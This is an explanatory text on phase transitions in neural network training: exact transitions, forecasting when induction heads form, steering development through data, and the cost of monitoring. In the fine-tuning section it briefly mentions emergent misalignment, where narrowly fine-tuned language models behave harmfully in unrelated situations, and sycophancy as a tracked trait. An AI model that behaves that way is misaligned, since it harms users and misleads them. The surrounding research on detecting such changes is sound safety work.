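Physicists use the term phase transition more strictly. They describe the change with an order parameter, a quantity that is typically zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, such as the magnetisation of iron. They also require non-analytic behaviour, which means the free energy or one of its derivatives has a break at the critical point. A finite system at a positive temperature normally has no such break, because its free energy is minus the logarithm of a sum of smooth exponentials. The break appears only in the limit of infinite size.

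By this standard, the Bayesian transition in the invented example is rounded. It would become a true jump only if the differences in loss and λ grew without limit.

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Liu Ziyin and Masahito Ueda found transitions that meet a strict definition even in finite networks. They let the temperature go to zero instead of letting the network's size go to infinity, so the free energy becomes the minimum of the training loss, including the penalty on large weights. Even if the loss is smooth, this minimum may not vary smoothly with a setting. They call a transition nth-order if the nth derivative of the minimum with respect to that setting is the first to jump.

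In the network abx with weight decay γ, for example, the best slope u = ab is max(0, s − γ), as before. For a given positive u, the penalty is smallest when a = b, where it equals γu, so the best u minimises ½(s − u)² + γu.

The lowest loss is γs − γ²/2 for γ below s and s²/2 above it. Its first derivative with respect to γ is s − γ below s and zero above it, so it has no jump at γ = s. The second derivative jumps there from −1 to 0, so the transition is second-order. The product u is the order parameter.

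With a third factor, the loss is ½(s − abc)² + (γ/2)(a² + b² + c²), and the product abc that minimizes it jumps. The table compares the two networks for s = 1.

| Weight decay γ | Best ab | Best abc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At γ ≈ 0.397, the solutions with abc = 0.5 and abc = 0 have equal loss. As γ increases past this value, the lowest-loss solution jumps from the nonzero one to zero, which is a first-order transition. The nonzero solution remains a local minimum until γ is about 0.47, and zero is a local minimum for every positive γ. Near the transition, the result of training without noise therefore depends on where it starts.

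Ziyin and Ueda prove that the order of the transition depends on depth in linear networks with random noise in their hidden units. They also prove that linear regression has no transition in γ. In experiments, they found the same dependence on depth in networks with tanh units. They warn that the theory may not cover ReLU units, which have a corner at zero.

These theorems concern the best parameters at each γ, not changes during training. Under gradient flow on an analytic loss, the loss is a smooth function of time, so a single run never has a strict transition in time. But a series of runs can approach such a transition. In the network abx without weight decay, smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before the loss drops but not the drop itself. The drop therefore approaches a jump, relative to the length of the wait, as the initial weights approach zero. Barak and colleagues similarly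 prove that, for the parity network built from products, the share of the time before convergence in which the error is at least 49 per cent approaches 1 as the problem grows.

### Order parameters in fine-tuning

Some researchers use order parameters more loosely, to describe rapid changes in behaviour. In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch did this for emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data behaves harmfully in unrelated situations. They defined properties such as alignment and verbosity in plain English and had another language model score the answers. They also measured how far the whole distribution of answers shifted and estimated how much of that shift each property captured. The behaviour changed later in training than the peak in gradient size indicated.

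An order parameter can also be measured from a model's internal signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes persona vectors, which are directions in those signals that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Changes in these traits during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching direction. Both methods can show when behaviour changes and in what respect, but neither establishes a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which would require the change to become discontinuous in some limit.

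### Tests for a real transition

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, of data subset and of prompt, and whether there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. The cases above suggest more specific tests:

- **Score the same outputs differently.** Use the log probability of the correct answer, and enough questions to detect a low success rate. If the jump disappears, the score produced it.
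- **Change the time axis and the checkpoints.** Plot the curve on linear and logarithmic axes, and save more checkpoints around the change. If the whole change falls between two checkpoints, nobody can tell how abrupt it was.
- **Separate the examples and the runs.** Two clusters of seeds at one setting suggest distinct solutions, whereas a single cluster that moves suggests gradual improvement.
- **Vary the size of the problem.** A true transition gets narrower relative to the wait, or to the critical value of the setting, as the system grows. A smooth change stops narrowing at some point.
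- **Raise a setting slowly, then lower it again.** In a first-order transition, the network tends to switch at different values on the way up and on the way down. The sweep has to be slow, because a network that is merely slow to adjust can show the same lag.
- **Block the proposed mechanism.** The penalty on grammatical attention in BERT, which obscured both of the usual onsets, was a test of this kind. A jump that came only from the scoring rule would have no such link to one internal structure.

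## Can a transition be predicted or steered?

An ability that forms quickly can appear between two safety evaluations. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined five of the public Pythia language models. Induction was absent after about 1 billion training tokens and well established after about 2 billion. That interval is about 0.3 per cent of the full run, so a developer who tested a model after every 1 per cent of training could find that the ability had formed but could not observe it forming. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, when abilities form this quickly, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about what the finished model can do.

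### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme based on phase transitions. The programme is named after developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps of its growth. Researchers would find each transition in a training run, trace it to a subset of the weights and identify the structure that forms there. They would then try to explain the finished network through the whole series of transitions. At best, developers could use this knowledge to keep a dangerous ability from forming, or stop training when they detected it.

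The founders, who include Daniel Murfet, conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. They also listed four ways in which the programme could fail:

- Most of the important structures might form gradually.
- Transitions might be too frequent to sort through.
- Each transition might involve too much of the network to interpret.
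- The structures might not add up to an understanding of the whole.

Later results give some support to the first two worries. The induction circuit in the small language model developed across three LLC stages, and Kangaslahti and colleagues found breakthroughs hidden inside smooth loss curves.

In the online discussion of the proposal, John Wentworth argued that the case for studying transitions was stronger than its proponents had claimed. Between transitions, behaviour changes slowly enough to extrapolate, so a transition is where a safety problem could arise without warning. Vanessa Kosoy thought the focus on transitions might be too narrow, because singular learning theory could help explain how networks generalise whether or not they change abruptly. She also saw two gaps in the theory. It describes ideal Bayesian inference, which requires too much computation to carry out, instead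 of SGD, and it doesn't explain what is special about neural networks among singular models.

Hoogland and colleagues had partly conceded the point about SGD in their proposal. A training run resembles the path of a single particle, and in physics a single particle does not undergo phase transitions. They argued that the two kinds of transition are still related because the same loss landscape shapes both.

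Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could recognise a transition in advance, and whether being able to do so would also speed up the development of more capable AI. Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions and that the learning coefficient seemed to respond earlier, for instance in the superposition model. He didn't know if it responded early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form. He didn't answer the second question.

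Most of the LLC evidence concerns runs that had already finished. The stage boundaries in the small language model depend on later checkpoints, because a plateau is recognisable only once the curve has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that nobody has yet shown that a transition can be predicted before it occurs. Two single-author manuscripts from July 2026 claim to have done so for induction heads, using attention scores instead of the LLC.

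### Dating induction from its precursor

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used the arrival of previous-token heads to predict when the induction heads that rely on them would form. For each head type, Dong took the best attention score in the model and recorded when it first reached 0.5. In five Pythia models, the two times had a nearly constant ratio:

t(induction) ≈ 1.241 × t(previous-token).

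If the previous-token score reaches 0.5 at step 600, for example, the induction score should reach 0.5 at about step 745. Dong fixed the constant before measuring six other Pythia models. All six predictions fell within 25 per cent of the measured time, with a median error of 5.0 per cent. A simpler version needed only one attention score, taken at step 512, when none of the models had induction yet. Its predictions also all fell within 25 per cent, with a median error of 12.8 per cent.

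The 25 per cent error limit is too loose to be much of a test. If induction arrives 1.241 times as late as its precursor, a forecast that both arrive together is wrong by only 19 per cent. Using the constant reduces the error from roughly 19 per cent to 5.

The held-out models also differ little from the fitted ones. Five are variants trained on data with duplicates removed, and the sixth is the 1-billion-parameter model. In the models Howe examined, induction appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, and Pythia has no public checkpoints in between. A fixed forecast of step 640 for every model would be within 25 per cent of the correct step if induction appeared between steps 512 and 853. Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, whose typical error was 42.5 per cent, but a fixed forecast would have been a harder baseline to beat.

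The gap between checkpoints affects the constant. Dong had to interpolate the arrival times, and changing the threshold or the interpolation rule gave median errors between 4.4 and 13.0 per cent. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, the ratio was 1.244. How closely that matches also depends on interpolation, because OLMo's public checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart.

All of these models had finished training years earlier. Dong fixed the constant before measuring the held-out models, which guards against fitting it to their results. But nobody has yet reported using it on a large model during training.

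### The rate law behind the constant

Dong derives the ratio from a formula for the rate at which a circuit forms, modelled on the formation of crystals:

J = N ν σ(c) e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as uncommitted attention heads, and ν is how often the random motion of training produces an attempt at forming it. The factor σ(c) grows with c, the share of training data that is useful, once c passes a minimum. K is the number of parts that must form together, β is the penalty for each part, and D is the rate at which training destroys partly formed circuits.

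The average wait is inversely proportional to the rate. If the other factors cancel, a circuit with K parts takes e^(β(K−1)) times as long to form as its one-part precursor. Dong counts two parts for induction, so β is log 1.241, or about 0.22. A circuit with four parts should then take about 1.9 times as long as its precursor. Dong measured 2.1 for one such circuit, but presents this as a check made afterwards, not a forecast.

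The derivation assumes that batch noise moves the network around thoroughly before the circuit forms, which nobody has proved for transformers. It also assumes that the circuit's parts are roughly independent and that having only some of them brings no benefit. Dong tested the last two assumptions on small networks that had to compute the parity of several bits. Circuits with three, four and five parts, each missing three, took 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to complete. The wait therefore depended mainly on how many parts were missing, at least in a task designed to give no reward for partial solutions.

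The accuracy of the Pythia forecasts is weaker support for the rate law, because the forecasts could succeed even if the law were wrong. Under the law, waiting times are memoryless, like the time until a radioactive atom decays, so only about 19 per cent fall within 25 per cent of their average. A precursor can still accurately predict when induction occurs if the two speed up or slow down together in each run. Dong found a strong correlation of this kind (0.89) between successive stages in small networks, but the rate law doesn't explain it.

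Neither the forecast nor the law uses measurements of the loss landscape's geometry. Dong infers the height of the barrier from waiting times and part counts, and never estimates the LLC or the Hessian. The forecast therefore doesn't test singular learning theory, which Dong criticises for describing which phases are favoured but not how fast a network reaches them.

### Forecasts for individual runs

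No outside group appears to have tested the constant 1.241. Howe comes closest to a replication, using thirty small two-layer transformers trained for the purpose with identical settings but different random seeds. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score reached 0.10 a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks reached that score in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

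Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new networks. Its predicted intervals contained the arrival time in all 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size made the 975-step lead about 2.3 times as long. The ratio of the two times was more stable, at about 1.19, and a forecast based on it held in all five runs at a new learning rate. That ratio is close to Dong's 1.241, but the two aren't directly comparable because Howe used a lower threshold for the precursor and measured induction by the network's predictions.

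A forecasting rule also must not raise false alarms when the ability never develops. Howe trained networks on text without repetition, where induction is useless, and the rule raised no false alarms. In a second language, attention to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction couldn't form. Also requiring an early sign of copying behaviour removed these errors. An alarm based on a single head can therefore fail because the head has more than one use.

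*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that abilities emerge sharply and at random when a model learns the attention patterns they need, based on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds per size. Timing can vary randomly between seeds and still be predictable within a run once the precursor has formed, as in Howe's networks, although Dong treats the claim that timing is random as refuted. The ten seeds per size would allow a better test of Dong's constant, but these runs also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

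The order in which a model acquires abilities may be easier to predict than when it acquires them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in a fairly consistent order, even across model families and training data. It suggests using this order to check whether a model is developing skills earlier or later than expected. This would reveal an ability that appears unusually early, but only if the tests included it.

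### Training settings and architecture

Changing the batch size or the context length is enough to move the arrival of induction. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of updates before induction heads emerge to

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent, but the model then needs about 55 per cent more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, mostly from one run per setting. The formula gives the same date for every model with the same batch size and context length, which is why a fixed date is a natural rival to Dong's forecast.

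Induction heads didn't form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often pairs of tokens recurred in the text. Less repetition slowed the heads' development after they emerged but didn't clearly change when they emerged. In the setting with the least repetition, they didn't emerge.

Changes to the architecture can have a similar effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models went through the transition earlier than usual. This experiment provides evidence about causes, as does the penalty on grammatical attention in BERT.

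### Steering by data

The effect of extra data can depend on when the network receives it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), a small model normally formed induction heads at about step 7,000. When induction examples were given more weight while the model was most responsive to them, the heads formed at about step 5,000. At other times, the same kind of change could delay learning or prevent it.

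*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contribute most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, with no concentration around the transition. When the researchers inserted such samples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, the samples promoted induction more than random ones did, whichever part of training they came from. Induction kept developing even after the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that window. These results are compatible with a sensitive period, because the experiment varied where the inserted samples came from but not when they were inserted. But the results suggest that removing a few examples just before a transition would do little to stop it.

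Dong reports that a Pythia model with 70 million parameters learned induction only when repeated-token passages made up enough of its training data and were added early enough. Induction formed in none of 12 runs when the passages made up 26 per cent of the data or less, but in 4 of 5 runs at 28 per cent. It formed about 506 steps after the passages were added if there was no wait, and 1,108 steps after if they were added following a wait of 600 steps. After a wait of 3,600 steps, it didn't form within another 4,400. The validation loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign that the network was losing the ability to learn induction.

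Re-initialising only the weights that determine where the heads attend restored that ability in 6 out of 6 runs, while re-initialising the weights that determine what they pass on restored it in none. This is good evidence that the heads had become fixed in other patterns. The minimum of about 27 per cent is unlikely to apply to normal training, though, because the original Pythia models learned induction from ordinary text. Dong's experiments used far less text than normal pretraining, and Dong doesn't claim that the constants from these experiments carry over.

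### Choosing data by its effect on structure

All of these experiments targeted a structure that researchers already understood. *Patterning* (2026) proposes a more general method based on susceptibilities, the measure of a network's response to small changes in the data that *Structural Inference* (2025) adapts from physics. If Δh is a small change in the data and χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, the change in structure is approximately

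Δμ = χ Δh.

Patterning starts with the desired Δμ and solves for the smallest Δh that produces it. Suppose one structural measure has a susceptibility of 2 to code and 1 to dialogue, and the target is an increase of 5. Adding 2 units of code and 1 of dialogue gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Adding 2.5 units of code alone would also work, but it is a larger change, with a squared size of 6.25 instead of 5.

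*Patterning* reports that, in several settings, data chosen this way predictably changed the structures that formed. But the equation holds only for small changes, and susceptibilities can change quickly during a transition, so researchers may have to measure them repeatedly just when the method matters most. Researchers have already measured susceptibilities in larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to find 510 interpretable groups of tokens in Pythia-14M, and the groups stayed coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper left using data to steer training for future work.

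Developers can also block an ability without knowing when it would form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge. Removing data can have side effects. In one experiment, deleting some personal information made a model memorise more of what remained. The survey also outlines a full control loop, in which developers monitor a measure during training, intervene when it leaves a preset range, and test the model again. According to the survey, no published system is known to do all of this at scale.

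### The cost of monitoring

Tracking the LLC through training can take as much compute as the training, because each step of the SGLD random walk needs a gradient, just as a training step does. Lau and colleagues used walks of 50,000 steps for linear networks with about 100 million parameters. Running one walk of that length at each of 100 checkpoints would take 5 million steps, compared with 143,000 steps in a Pythia training run. The monitoring would use about 35 times as much compute as the training if both used the same batch size, and about the same amount if the monitoring used batches 32 times smaller.

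Shorter walks take less compute but may give less reliable estimates. With the 700 steps that Cullen and colleagues used, 100 checkpoints would need 70,000 steps, about half the length of a Pythia training run at the same batch size. Estimating each head separately multiplies the compute by the number of heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes these estimates as computationally intensive and notes that researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

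By contrast, Dong's attention scores need only a forward pass at each checkpoint, with no gradients. Researchers could use these scores because they already knew that a previous-token head precedes induction. The LLC doesn't require such knowledge, so it could in principle reveal a change that nobody was looking for. Howe points out that most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor, and someone would have to find one before Dong's method could be used.
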